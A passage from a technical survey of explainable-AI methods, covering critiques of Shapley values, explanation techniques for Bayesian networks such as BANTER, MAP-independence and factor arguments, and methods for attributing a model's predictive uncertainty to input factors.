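When A is 1, the prediction is 40% whatever B is, so A is sufficient by itself. Yet B has the larger Shapley value. Someone who knows neither factor expects 35%. Learning A first raises this to 40%, and learning B then adds nothing. Learning B first raises it to 45%, and learning A then lowers it to 40%. Averaged over the two orders, A's changes of +5 and −5 points come to zero, while B's changes of 0 and +10 come to 5 points.

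Marques-Silva and Huang's *Explainability is Not a Game* gives a longer example, in which a college predicts how many extracurricular activities its students will join. The model predicts one activity for every honors student. For an honors student from a city household who studies science, the Shapley values are 0 for honors, 0.08 for the city and −0.50 for science. If the college changes only its predictions for arts students outside the honors program, from 4 and 7 activities to 2 and 3, the value for honors rises to 0.28 and ranks first, even though the model still predicts one activity for every honors student.

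The problem also occurs outside these artificial examples. Marques-Silva and Huang examined every yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no factors, and over 99% of the functions had at least one of the problems on their list. The most extreme problem, where every relevant factor scores zero and every irrelevant factor gets a nonzero score, occurs in the college example but in none of these functions. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models with numerical outputs, including models whose outputs change smoothly.

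*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the reply that the two methods measure different things, arguing that a factor can be crucial to a prediction and still get a score of zero. It also quotes Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a factor with no influence gets a contribution of zero.

The reply seems right about the mathematics. The Shapley requirements give zero to a factor that adds nothing to *any* set, and B adds 10 points when A is unknown. A factor that has influence can also get a zero, because its positive and negative changes can cancel. A Shapley value compares the case with an average over other possible cases, so it must depend on predictions for people unlike the honors student. But the critics are right about how people tend to read the scores. An applicant who took a zero to mean "changing this won't help" could overlook the only factor that would help.

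The example with A and B also treats any change in the number as a change in the outcome. With a decision threshold of 30%, B is relevant, because B = 1 makes the prediction 40% or 50%, which is enough for a "yes". With a threshold of 45%, B is irrelevant again. Similarly, breathlessness is irrelevant to the patient's referral at the 3% threshold but has a Shapley value of 5.7 points.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the problem to the value function v, which says what each set of known factors is worth, and not to Shapley's formula. Létoffé and colleagues accordingly keep the formula and base v on sufficiency. In the simplest version, v is 1 for a sufficient set and 0 for any other. For the breathless smoker, this gives:

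| Referral threshold | Smoking | X-ray | Breathlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2% | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

An irrelevant factor now always gets zero, a property that *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) calls consistency with relevancy. But the scores no longer reflect the strength of the evidence. At 10%, the three findings get equal scores because the referral needs all of them, even though the X-ray provides almost twice as much evidence as breathlessness.

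## Which variables and paths matter in a Bayesian network?

Shapley values and sufficient sets describe how a prediction depends on a model's inputs, regardless of the steps in between. In a Bayesian network, the variables between the evidence and the conclusion have their own names and probabilities, so an explanation can also describe how one led to the other.

The Cancer network shows little of this, because smoking, the X-ray and breathlessness are all directly connected to cancer. ASIA, a well-known teaching network about lung disease, has eight variables and longer paths. In ASIA, smoking can cause lung cancer and bronchitis, and travel can expose a patient to tuberculosis. A variable called "tuberculosis or cancer", which is true if the patient has either disease, affects both the X-ray and breathlessness. Bronchitis can also cause breathlessness. Nobody observes "tuberculosis or cancer"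 directly, but any inference from the X-ray to cancer has to go through it.

*Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (Sevilla, 2021) gives an example of a question about ASIA that SHAP doesn't answer directly. If a patient has bronchitis, the network raises the probability of breathlessness. A Shapley value can show that bronchitis mattered, but not how much of the rise came along the direct arrow and how much came through smoking and lung cancer. On that indirect path, bronchitis is evidence of smoking, smoking makes lung cancer more likely, and lung cancer causes breathlessness.

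### Evidence that flows against the arrows

In a causal network the arrows run from causes to effects, but evidence can travel in either direction. Lacave and Díez describe three patterns of inference:

- *Predictive* inference goes from cause to effect, as from smoking to cancer.
- *Diagnostic* inference goes from effect to cause, as from a positive X-ray to cancer.
- *Intercausal* inference goes from one cause to another cause of the same effect, as from pollution to smoking.

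Intercausal inference is the hardest to follow, because the path between two causes is closed until somebody observes their common effect or one of its consequences. So smoking and pollution are independent in the population as a whole but become dependent among people with cancer. Once a biopsy has confirmed the disease, learning that pollution was high lowers the probability of smoking from 82.5% to 52%. Researchers call this *explaining away*, because the pollution already accounts for the cancer. Explaining away is typical of models in which each cause can produce the effect by itself.

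A positive X-ray also opens the path between smoking and pollution, but the effect is small. The X-ray raises the probability of smoking from 30% to 32.1%, and learning that pollution is high then lowers it to 32.0%. A positive X-ray is weak evidence of cancer in someone we know nothing else about, so there is little for pollution to explain away.

### INSITE, BANTER and Elvira

INSITE, which Suermondt described in a 1992 Stanford thesis, searched for the findings that influenced the conclusion and the paths by which they did so. It removed findings from the record, one at a time or in groups, and measured how much the conclusion's probabilities changed. It then listed the chains of variables from each influential finding to the conclusion and discarded any chain containing a variable whose probability had hardly changed. According to Lacave and Díez, its main weakness was computing time,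 which grew exponentially with the number of variables and arrows.

BANTER, a tutoring program for diagnosis, instead started with an empty record and added each finding by itself. The paper *BANTER* (Haddawy, Jacobson and Kahn, 1997) gives the example of a 41-year-old woman with acute abdominal pain. Her probability of gallstones was 12.8% before any findings and 22.7% after all of them. Guarding (tensed abdominal muscles) raised it to 17.5% by itself, and her age raised it to 17.2%. The program then showed how each finding was connected to gallstones. Age influences gallstones directly, while guarding is a sign of an inflamed gallbladder, which gallstones can cause.

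To measure the strength of a path from a finding to the conclusion, BANTER calculated how much the finding changed each variable along the path and used the smallest change. If a finding had many paths to the conclusion, the program showed only the five strongest, favoring shorter paths when strengths were equal.

Haddawy and colleagues point out that removing findings and adding them fail in different cases. When either of two findings can replace the other, like the X-ray and the CT scan in the triage model, removing one at a time misses both, but BANTER would report them. Suppose instead that a disease has a probability of 10%, one finding alone leaves it unchanged, another alone raises it to 20%, and the two together lower it to 1%, as can happen with explaining away. BANTER would miss the finding that has no effect by itself, while INSITE would report it.

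Elvira, a program that several Spanish universities developed for building and using Bayesian networks, displayed explanations on the graph. It used colour to mark an arrow as positive if a higher value of the parent makes higher values of the child more likely, whatever values the child's other parents take. All four arrows in the Cancer network are positive. Elvira could also store several versions of a case and colour each variable according to whether its probability had risen or fallen from one version to the next. A doctor could add a finding and see its effect on the whole network.

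### Supporting and conflicting evidence

Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020) wanted explanations that a doctor could use in an emergency without choosing any settings. Their method, described in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, builds on INSITE but avoids its slow searches. It produces up to three levels of explanation, and the doctor can stop reading after any of them.

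The first level lists the significant findings. The method removes each finding in turn and measures how far the probabilities of the target, the variable being predicted, move from P to Q. It uses the *Hellinger distance*,

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √[ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ],

where the sum runs over the target's possible values. The distance lies between 0 and 1, and it counts a change from 90% to 91% as larger than a change from 50% to 51%. An earlier version by Kyrimi and Marsh, in *A Progressive Explanation of Inference in ‘Hybrid’ Bayesian Networks*, used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is undefined for some pairs of distributions.

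A threshold then decides which findings to show. In the published example, a finding initially has to move the target at least as far as a change that goes halfway back to the base rate. If fewer than half of the findings pass, the method lowers the threshold in steps until at least half of them do. For the breathless smoker, the calculation gives:

| Finding removed | Probability of cancer | Hellinger distance |
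|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 6.7% | 0.180 |
| Smoking | 10.3% | 0.134 |
| Breathlessness | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| *Threshold: halfway to the base rate* | 12.8% | 0.107 |

The X-ray and smoking pass the threshold, and they make up more than half of the findings, so the threshold stays the same. Breathlessness falls short of it by less than 0.2 percentage points, so the explanation would leave out a finding that nearly doubles the probability of cancer. A doctor could wrongly conclude that the network had not used it.

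The method next sorts the significant findings by direction. A finding *supports* the prediction if removing it moves the probability in the same direction as removing all the evidence, and *conflicts* with the prediction if removing it has the opposite effect. All of the patient's findings support the increase. A breathless smoker with a *negative* X-ray has a 0.9% chance of cancer, against a base rate of 1.16%. The X-ray supports this small decrease, while smoking and breathlessness conflict with it. The X-ray is also *dominant*, because removing it alone changes the probability more than removing all the evidence. If the target has more than two possible values, a finding can support the change in probability for some values and conflict with it for others. The method labels such a finding *mixed*.

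The second level lists the intermediate variables. To find them quickly, the method searches only the target's *Markov blanket*, which consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once all of these are known, nothing else in the network affects the target's probability. The method keeps the unobserved variables in the blanket that lie on an open path from a significant finding to the target. For the breathless smoker there are none, so the explanation ends after the first level. If there are intermediate variables, a third level lists the findings that support or conflict with the change in each.

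Kyrimi and colleagues show all three levels for an injured patient whose risk of coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, is 11%, which is 14% higher than the average trauma patient's. The supporting findings are at least 500 ml of fluids before reaching hospital, a low consciousness score, blood in the chest and a high-energy injury. The conflicting findings are normal lactate, a systolic blood pressure of 168 and no long-bone fracture.

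Unlike a list of scores for the findings, the second level shows that the small overall increase in the risk of coagulopathy combines two opposing effects. The method keeps only tissue injury and perfusion (the supply of oxygen to the tissues) from the 11 variables in the target's blanket. The probability of severe tissue injury is 49%, more than three times the average, and the probability of normal perfusion is 95%, also above average. The likelier injury raises the risk of coagulopathy, while the good oxygen supply lowers it.

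To save time, Kyrimi and colleagues remove only one finding at a time and accept that this can miss findings that overlap or interact. The Markov blanket is another shortcut, but in a large network it can leave out important variables between distant evidence and the target. They suggest a further level that would also include the Markov blanket of each variable in the original blanket.

### Unobserved variables that could change the answer

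A doctor may also want to know whether something nobody has checked could change the diagnosis. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (Kwisthout, 2022) proposes a test for this. The MAP (*maximum a posteriori*) answer is the most probable combination of values for the variables the doctor wants to know about. For the breathless smoker, it is "no cancer".

An answer is *MAP-independent* of an unobserved variable if it would stay the most probable answer whatever value that variable turned out to have. In symbols, with evidence e, answer h* and unobserved variable R, the requirement is

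h* = the h that maximizes P(h | e, R = r), for every value r.

The patient's exposure to pollution is unknown. The probability of cancer is 23% if exposure is low and 34% if it is high. "No cancer" is more probable in both cases, so the answer is MAP-independent of pollution.

This is a weaker requirement than conditional independence, under which learning about pollution could not change the probability at all. Kwisthout argues that under conditional independence, too many variables count as relevant, including many that don't help a person understand why one answer was chosen over the others.

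An unobserved variable can matter even if it turns out to have its usual value. In one of Kwisthout's examples, a machine part works with probability 0.6. Hypothesis A has probability 0.6 if the part works and 0.3 if it is faulty. If nobody checks the part, A has probability 0.48, so "not A" is the more probable answer. Finding that the part works would change the answer to A.

Two variables can also be irrelevant separately but relevant together. Suppose that there are two tests that nobody has run, B and E. B would be positive with probability 0.6 and E with probability 0.4, and the probability of A depends on both:

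| | E positive | E negative | E unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| B positive | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| B negative | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| B unknown | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

No single test result raises the probability of A above one half, but two positive results do. The answer "not A" is therefore *weakly* MAP-independent of the two tests but not *strongly* MAP-independent, which would require the answer to stay the same for every combination of their values.

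The strong version takes much more computation to check than the weak one. Twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million combinations, and the obvious algorithm has to find the most probable answer for each one. The weak version needs only 40 such calculations. Kwisthout proves that a closely related form of the strong test is co-NP^PP-complete. There may be exponentially many combinations to search for a counterexample, and in a large network even the probability calculation needed to check one can be intractable. Finding the largest set of variables that couldn't change the answer is probably harder still. But checking one variable or a small set is feasible whenever finding the MAP answer is, and that may be enough for a doctor deciding whether to order a particular test.

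In practice, few variables may matter. Kwisthout and Schroeder (2024), in *Speeding up approximate MAP by applying domain knowledge about relevant variables*, examine one query on ALARM, a patient-monitoring network with 37 variables. Of the 13 variables that were neither observed nor part of the answer, they found four relevant and nine irrelevant. They counted a variable as relevant if its *intrinsic relevance* exceeded 10%. Intrinsic relevance is the share of combinations of the other unobserved variables' values for which changing this variable's value would change the answer.

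Kwisthout cites three other ways to grade MAP-independence: the total probability of the values that leave the answer unchanged, the proportion of such values, and the average number of parts of the answer that would change. For the machine part, the first is 0.4 and the second is 0.5.

A more serious objection is that MAP-independence ignores large changes in probability that don't reverse the answer. Suppose the breathless smoker has not had the X-ray yet. A positive result would give a 24.4% chance of cancer and a negative one 0.9%, but "no cancer" is the most probable answer in both cases, so the X-ray counts as irrelevant. Nothing in the Cancer network can raise the probability of cancer to 50%, so every unobserved variable counts as irrelevant for every patient.

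Replacing the most probable answer with a decision threshold helps with this example. At a 3% referral threshold, the X-ray becomes relevant, but pollution still does not. The explanation then depends on the threshold. Kyrimi and colleagues describe this as a disadvantage of another method, which explains a classifier's decisions, because a decision aid may show a risk that varies smoothly. A doctor who uses the probability itself would probably learn more about pollution's importance from the range of 23% to 34% than from the word "irrelevant".

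### The effect of a path

*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) uses paths as the units of explanation. A *factor argument* is a path, possibly with several branches, that carries evidence from one or more findings to the target. The "factors" are the local tables along the path.

The method imitates *message passing*, a standard algorithm for computing probabilities in a network. At each local table, the algorithm combines the evidence arriving from one side and passes the result to the next variable. Message passing gives exact answers if the network has no loops and approximate ones otherwise, but it mixes the contributions of all the paths, which factor arguments are meant to keep separate.

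The basic calculation is the *step effect*, which measures what one local table adds to the evidence on its way to a variable X:

step effect on X = Σ (table × incoming evidence) / Σ table.

Both sums run over all the other variables in the table. The numerator is what the table implies about X given the evidence, and dividing by the denominator removes what the table implies about X without any evidence.

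For the positive X-ray, the numerator is 0.90 for cancer and 0.20 for no cancer, and the denominator is 1 for both. The effect is therefore 4.5 to 1 in favour of cancer. The *strength* of an argument is the logarithm of this ratio. The X-ray has a strength of 1.50 and breathlessness has a strength of 0.77, the same as their weights of evidence. With more than two outcomes, the method compares the effect on one outcome with the average effect on the others.

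For smoking, however, the step effect is too low, because it uses only the numbers in the cancer table and ignores how common each row is. The two rows for smokers, 5% and 3%, average 4%, while all four rows average 2.5%. Going from 2.5% to 4% multiplies the odds by 1.6, a strength of 0.48. In the population most people are non-smokers in low pollution, so the real change is from 1.16% to 3.2%, a weight of evidence of 1.03. The method therefore ranks smoking behind breathlessness, although smoking is the stronger evidence. Multiplying the prior odds by all three effects gives a 15.6% chance of cancer instead of 24.4%.

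Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is a heuristic without a clear probabilistic meaning. But the definition usefully gives an argument a strength of zero if the argument's evidence blocks every path to the target.

For a longer path, the method repeats the calculation table by table, using each result as the evidence for the next step. If several steps lead to the same variable, it multiplies their effects. In ASIA, suppose a patient has an abnormal X-ray but doesn't have tuberculosis. The X-ray favours "tuberculosis or cancer" by about 20 to 1. With tuberculosis ruled out, the whole effect passes on to cancer, and the argument has a strength of 2.98.

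### When two paths belong together

Earlier work on arguments distinguished *convergent* arguments, each of which supports the conclusion by itself, from *linked* ones, which depend on each other. A good explanation should present convergent arguments separately and linked ones together. Sevilla and colleagues turn this distinction into a calculation, in which two arguments are independent if the product of their separate effects equals their combined effect.

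In their example network, A and B are each true half of the time, and C is true exactly when both are. The probability of C starts at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Learning that A is true multiplies these odds by 3, which correctly gives even odds. Learning only that B is true has the same effect. If we treated the two arguments as independent, we would multiply the odds by 3 twice and get 3 to 1, or 75%. But C is certain when A and B are both true. The two arguments are linked, so an explanation has to present them as one.

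The X-ray and the absence of tuberculosis are linked in the same way. By the same formula, the X-ray alone favours cancer by only 1.9 to 1, because tuberculosis could also explain the X-ray result. The absence of tuberculosis alone does not change the probability of cancer. Together they favour cancer by about 20 to 1, far more than the product of their separate effects.

The method allows a small difference, because requiring exact equality would force it to join arguments that barely affect each other. It measures the difference by dividing the combined effect by the product of the separate effects and finding the outcome for which the resulting log-odds are furthest from zero. If this distance is below a chosen threshold, the arguments may appear separately. For example, the two routes from bronchitis to breathlessness aren't exactly independent, since both end at the same local table,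 but Sevilla found that they were within a threshold of 0.03.

The search for the arguments to show works like this:

1. Find every path from each finding to the target that doesn't visit any variable twice.
2. Form combinations of these paths, starting with the smallest.
3. For each combination, compare its effect with the product of the effects of its parts, for every way of dividing it.
4. If some division comes within the threshold, treat the parts as separate arguments. Otherwise, keep the combination as a single argument.
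5. Drop any argument that is contained in a larger one.
6. Sort the remaining arguments by strength and show the strongest.

The number of paths can grow factorially with the number of variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of paths. A practical version therefore limits the length of the paths, the number of paths in a combination, or both. These limits can leave dependent arguments separate, so the program then tests the arguments in pairs and merges any pair that fails the independence test. Larger groups of arguments may still be dependent.

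### From paths to sentences

The program turns each argument into text with fixed templates. It starts with the observations and then describes one step at a time. A step along an arrow gets the verb "causes", and a step against an arrow gets "is evidence that". An adverb gives the strength of the step, according to the change in log-odds:

| Change in log-odds | Adverb |
|---|---|
| More than 10 | Certainly |
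| 1 to 10 | Strongly |
| 0.5 to 1 | Moderately |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Weakly |
| Less than 0.1 | Tenuously |

For the breathless smoker, the text would state that the positive X-ray is evidence that cancer becomes strongly more likely. It would use "moderately" for breathlessness and "weakly" for smoking, although smoking's actual weight of evidence falls in the "strongly" category. The categories are also very uneven. "Strongly" covers evidence that multiplies the odds by anything from 2.7 to 22,000, so an X-ray that multiplies them by 4.5 gets the same adverb as near-conclusive evidence.

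Intercausal steps can use a *contrastive* template, which handles explaining away better than a plain list of steps. The program first works out what would follow if only the common effect were known, then shows how the other cause changes that conclusion. In Sevilla's example, a wet floor usually suggests rain, but if we know that a sprinkler was on, we have less reason to think it rained. For the ASIA patient, the explanation would be that "tuberculosis or cancer" usually points to lung cancer, and that the absence of tuberculosis makes this conclusion more certain. Another template, the *overview*, gives only the observations and the conclusion.

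Babakov and colleagues used verbal explanations of separate paths in their 2025 study with lay readers. A language model could probably make such text read more naturally, but it would still need a correct list of arguments. Unlike fixed templates, it could also add a plausible causal story that isn't in the network.

### How well the arguments match the network

If the arguments captured the full influence of the evidence, multiplying the prior odds by all their effects would give the network's posterior odds. Sevilla and colleagues tested this on seven networks of 5 to 37 variables from the bnlearn repository, including Cancer, ASIA and ALARM. For each network, they chose random evidence and a random target 200 times and compared the result with that of message passing. They let each argument combine at most two paths.

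The average error was between 7 and 14 percentage points, depending on the network. The rank correlation between the two sets of probabilities was at least 0.92 in every network, so a query with a high probability under one method nearly always had a high one under the other. Sevilla and colleagues conclude that the method is qualitatively right, though it tends to exaggerate the strength of the arguments. But it understates the argument from the patient's smoking history.

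The correlation seems weaker evidence than it looks. The method takes the prior probability of each target from message passing, so it would rank many queries correctly even if the arguments added little. Sevilla's 2021 version of the test included a useful comparison, which was to ignore the evidence and always answer with the prior:

| Network and measure | Error with arguments | Error with the prior alone |
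|---|---|---|
| ASIA, mean error in probability | 7.8 points | 17.2 points |
| ALARM, mean error in probability | 8.6 points | 22.4 points |
| ASIA, mean error in log-odds | 1.28 | 1.49 |
| ALARM, mean error in log-odds | 2.01 | 2.06 |

When error is measured in probability, the arguments cut the average by more than half. When it is measured in log-odds, they do only slightly better than ignoring all the evidence, and in ALARM the difference almost disappears. The weak log-odds result matters for rare diseases, because an error of 8 percentage points is tolerable if the true probability is 50% but not if it is 1%. Sevilla suggests that the limits on path length and combinations may have made the ALARM results worse. But in the 2024 test, allowing larger combinations made no significant difference to the error.

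The test also checks only the total. If one argument is too strong and another too weak, the errors can cancel, so the total is right but the explanation is wrong. Checking the individual arguments is harder, because there is no agreed true value for the strength of a path.

Computing time limits the method to fairly small networks. Even when each argument had at most two paths, the time rose steeply with the number of variables and with *treewidth*, a measure of how far a graph is from a tree. Sevilla and colleagues recommend the current version for networks of around 20 variables with a treewidth of 2. The largest network they tried before the running time became unreasonable was ALARM, which has 37 variables and a treewidth of 4.

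## Which factors make a model unsure?

The Cancer network's 24.4% chance of cancer for the breathless smoker assumes that the ten numbers in its tables are exact, but in practice somebody has to estimate them. Suppose a hospital estimated the X-ray's 20% false-alarm rate from a handful of patients, and its records fit 10% or 30% equally well. The probability of cancer would be 39% with the lower rate and 18% with the higher one. The difference comes from the X-ray result, because without it both versions of the network give 6.7%.

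Some models output this kind of uncertainty along with the probability, and since at least 2017 researchers have looked for ways to trace it to particular factors.

### Noise and lack of data

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the world. Patients with identical records can have different outcomes, and collecting more records of the same kind won't change that. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from having too little data, so more data can reduce it.

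A common way to tell them apart is to train an *ensemble*, a set of models for the same task that differ in their random starting points or training samples. Suppose patients A and B both get an average prediction of 50%. Every model in the ensemble predicts 50% for A, but for B half predict 5% and half predict 95%.

*Entropy* measures the uncertainty in a yes-or-no prediction p as

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

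For a prediction with two possible outcomes, entropy is 0 when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50%. In an ensemble, the total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, and the noise is the average entropy of the members' predictions. The difference, called mutual information, measures how much the members disagree. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard.

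| Patient | Members' predictions | Total | Noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| B | Half 5%, half 95% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

More training data on similar patients should help with B but not with A, who probably needs a new test. In practice the remedies overlap, because noisy outcomes also make it harder to learn a model. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) therefore divides epistemic uncertainty further, into a part due to noise and a part due to a shortage of similar cases in the training data. More informative factors or cleaner labels can reduce the first part, and more records of similar cases can reduce the second.

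An early way to find the factors that make a model unsure was to measure how much a small change in each one affects each kind of uncertainty. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017), a factor that strongly affects the noise probably interacts with something nobody measured. If a factor strongly affects epistemic uncertainty, operators should watch it and try to keep it in the range where the model is confident.

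### The smallest change that would make the model confident

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, adapted counterfactual explanations to uncertainty. Their method, CLUE, looks for a small, plausible change to a case that would make the model confident. It minimizes

uncertainty of the changed case + λ × distance from the original case,

where λ sets how much a large change counts against an explanation. The user can choose which kind of uncertainty to reduce.

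Changing the factors directly can produce nonsense, such as a speckled image that no one would recognize as a digit but that the model classifies with confidence. CLUE avoids this with a second model, an autoencoder, which learns from the data how to compress a case into a short code and rebuild it:

1. Compress the original case into a code.
2. Rebuild a case from the code, then compute its uncertainty and its distance from the original.
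3. Adjust the code slightly to lower the sum of the two terms.
4. Repeat until the sum stops falling, for at most 35 rounds.
5. Show the user which factors changed.

To check whether these changes address real uncertainty, the researchers needed data whose true probabilities they knew. They trained generative models on five real datasets and ran the tests on artificial data from those models. Testing two kinds of uncertainty on each dataset made ten tasks. They compared CLUE with a method that takes a single step in the direction that lowers uncertainty fastest, and with one that replaces selected factors with their expected values.

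CLUE won four tasks and tied one on a score that combined the uncertainty removed with the size of the change. A second score used the plausibility of the changed case instead of the size of the change. Antorán and colleagues say CLUE won eight tasks on this score, but their printed results show six wins and a tie. CLUE did best on images with 784 pixels, while the replacement method won on law-school records with four factors.

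They also ran a user study with machine-learning graduate students. Each question showed one case where the model was uncertain and a similar one where it was certain, and asked whether the model would be certain about a third. Ten people tried each way of choosing the certain case:

| Source of the certain case | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% |
| Chosen by other people | 62% |
| Chosen at random | 62% |
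| Single step | 53% |

The gap is large, though the groups were small and the participants already understood such models. The single-step explanations did worse than random ones, so giving a poor explanation of uncertainty can be worse than giving no explanation.

CLUE's explanations also depend on how good its autoencoder is. When the autoencoder was weak, compressing and rebuilding an uncertain image greatly reduced the model's uncertainty before the search had changed anything. The explanation then highlighted details the autoencoder couldn't reproduce, whether or not they had caused the uncertainty.

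*Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) extended CLUE to return several different changes for one case, and added a summary for auditing the whole model. More recent work mostly uses uncertainty to improve ordinary counterfactuals. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) searches for changes that reverse a decision while avoiding regions of high uncertainty. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) requires high confidence and low variance, so that the advice is likely to remain valid after the model is updated. A refused applicant may care more about whether the advice will remain valid than about why the model was unsure.

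### Shapley values for entropy

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) applies Shapley's formula to the entropy of the prediction. For the breathless smoker, the entropy rises from 0.09 bits at the base rate to 0.80 bits with all three findings. The X-ray accounts for 0.32 bits of the rise, smoking for 0.22 and breathlessness for 0.16. All three make the network less certain because, without them, it gives cancer a probability close to zero.

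This ranking matches the one for the prediction, but the two can differ. A test result that moves a probability from 20% to 80% changes the prediction by 60 percentage points but leaves the entropy at 0.72 bits. A factor can also affect the uncertainty without affecting the prediction, which is easiest to see when the model predicts a quantity. In Watson and colleagues' example, the outcome follows a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation Z. Ordinary Shapley values give X all the credit and Z none, although Z determines how far the outcome is likely to fall from the prediction.

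A test on simulated data used ten factors, five of which affected only the mean of the outcome and five only its variance. One model predicted the mean and another predicted the variance. In each model, the Shapley values of the five irrelevant factors clustered around zero. With half of the data deleted, the variance model's ranking still put a relevant factor above an irrelevant one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

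In another test, they added a little random noise to one factor in each of four real datasets, three of them medical or sonar classification tasks with many measurements. The method gave the altered factors large positive or negative values, so it could help a hospital notice that a scanner has drifted. For medical records, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) takes a simpler approach. It reconstructs each factor and treats the reconstruction error as that factor's share of the uncertainty. An unusual value may not affect the model much, so one version multiplies the error by the factor's importance to the prediction.

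In their experiments, Watson and colleagues use a version of the entropy calculation that needs less computation. It averages the entropies of complete cases instead of taking the entropy of an average prediction. In the Cancer network, this version starts from 0.06 bits, the average uncertainty once all three findings are known. Its values therefore measure the patient's uncertainty relative to the average patient's, not relative to the uncertainty before any tests.

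In *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) extend the method to forecasts with several parts, such as bike rentals in eight two-hour blocks of a day. A factor can affect how strongly the parts move together without changing the uncertainty of any one part. In their simulation, such a factor scored zero when they explained each part separately, but made the largest negative contribution to the terms for dependence between parts. Another factor, which changed only the average forecast, correctly scored zero throughout. On one real weekend, the 6 a.m. temperature reduced the uncertainty of the whole day's forecast while making the blocks more dependent on each other.

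### Contributions with their own uncertainty

A *Gaussian process* is a model that predicts a bell curve for each case instead of a single number. The curve is usually wider for cases far from the training data. *Explaining the Uncertain* (Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic, 2023) carries this uncertainty through the Shapley formula, so each factor's contribution is also a bell curve. Its center is the ordinary Shapley value of the average prediction, and its width shows how uncertain that contribution is.

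This width does not measure how much a factor adds to the prediction's uncertainty. Suppose two symptoms together add 10 points to a model's risk score, but they nearly always occur together in the data, so the split is equally likely to be 2 and 8 or 8 and 2. The total difference from a patient with neither symptom is certain, but each symptom's contribution has a variance of 9. If we apply the Shapley formula to the variance of the prediction, both symptoms get zero, because each adds 9 to the variance when it comes first and removes 9 when it comes last.

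Chau and colleagues illustrate their method on house prices in 20,640 Californian districts, where the factors' contributions generally became less uncertain with more training data. On records from 569 breast tumours, two measurements made similar average contributions to one prediction, but one contribution was much more uncertain than the other. A doctor who saw only the averages would have had no reason to trust one less.

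The researchers also rank factors across all patients by the average size of their contributions, counting the uncertainty. This seems a doubtful measure of importance, because a factor can move up the list just because its contribution is uncertain. For example, a contribution that averages zero with a standard deviation of 1 has an average size of 0.8. The examples also don't test whether the intervals are the right width.

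Computing time was another limitation. Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, found a faster exact method for Gaussian processes that add up separate functions of single factors and combinations of factors. With 22 factors, it took 0.62 seconds, while directly calculating the averages alone took more than 2,600 seconds. They also use the bell curves to estimate the probability that one factor matters more than another, which is probably easier to use than two overlapping intervals.

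For ensembles, Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, explain each member's prediction and calculate how the factors' contributions vary together across members. This gives a table with a variance for each factor and a covariance for each pair. With suitable attribution methods, all the entries sum to the variance of the prediction. In the example of the two symptoms, the variances are 9 and 9 and the two covariance entries are −9 each, so the sum is zero, which matches the prediction's variance. A chart of only the variances would wrongly suggest that both symptoms make the prediction uncertain.

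There is still no agreed general way to carry uncertainty from training into attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists this as an open problem, including the question of what a distribution over a single factor's contribution should mean.

### When the estimate itself is wrong

In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty explanations on eight measures, using wine-quality records and handwritten digits. They kept only the variances from Bley and colleagues' table. When they repeated the wine explanations with different random seeds, the factor rankings had correlations of about 0.97 for methods that calculate contributions directly from the network, but only about 0.12 for LIME and 0.01 for sampled Shapley values. Sampling methods like these two add their own noise, which this approach counts as disagreement within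 the model.

Another test pushed one wine measurement far outside its usual range. That measurement rose in the uncertainty ranking under the direct methods but fell under sampled Shapley values and LIME. On the digits, altered patches fell in the ranking under every method. Schiller and colleagues could not tell whether the explanations or the test had failed.

Removing the top-ranked factors to see whether the uncertainty falls is an unreliable test of these explanations, because removal can create a case unlike anything in the training data, which adds epistemic uncertainty. Checking explanations against common sense is also risky. For example, a house's unusually large size can both raise its predicted price and make that price uncertain, yet some researchers expected factors that cause uncertainty to count against the prediction.

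Even an explanation that passes these tests explains only the model's *estimate* of its uncertainty. Suppose we train ten naive Bayes models on records in which the clerk enters every X-ray twice. With enough data, all ten would give the breathless smoker about 59% instead of 24.4%. The split would show almost no disagreement, leaving almost no epistemic uncertainty to explain. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that analyses often omit the error that comes from using the wrong kind of model.

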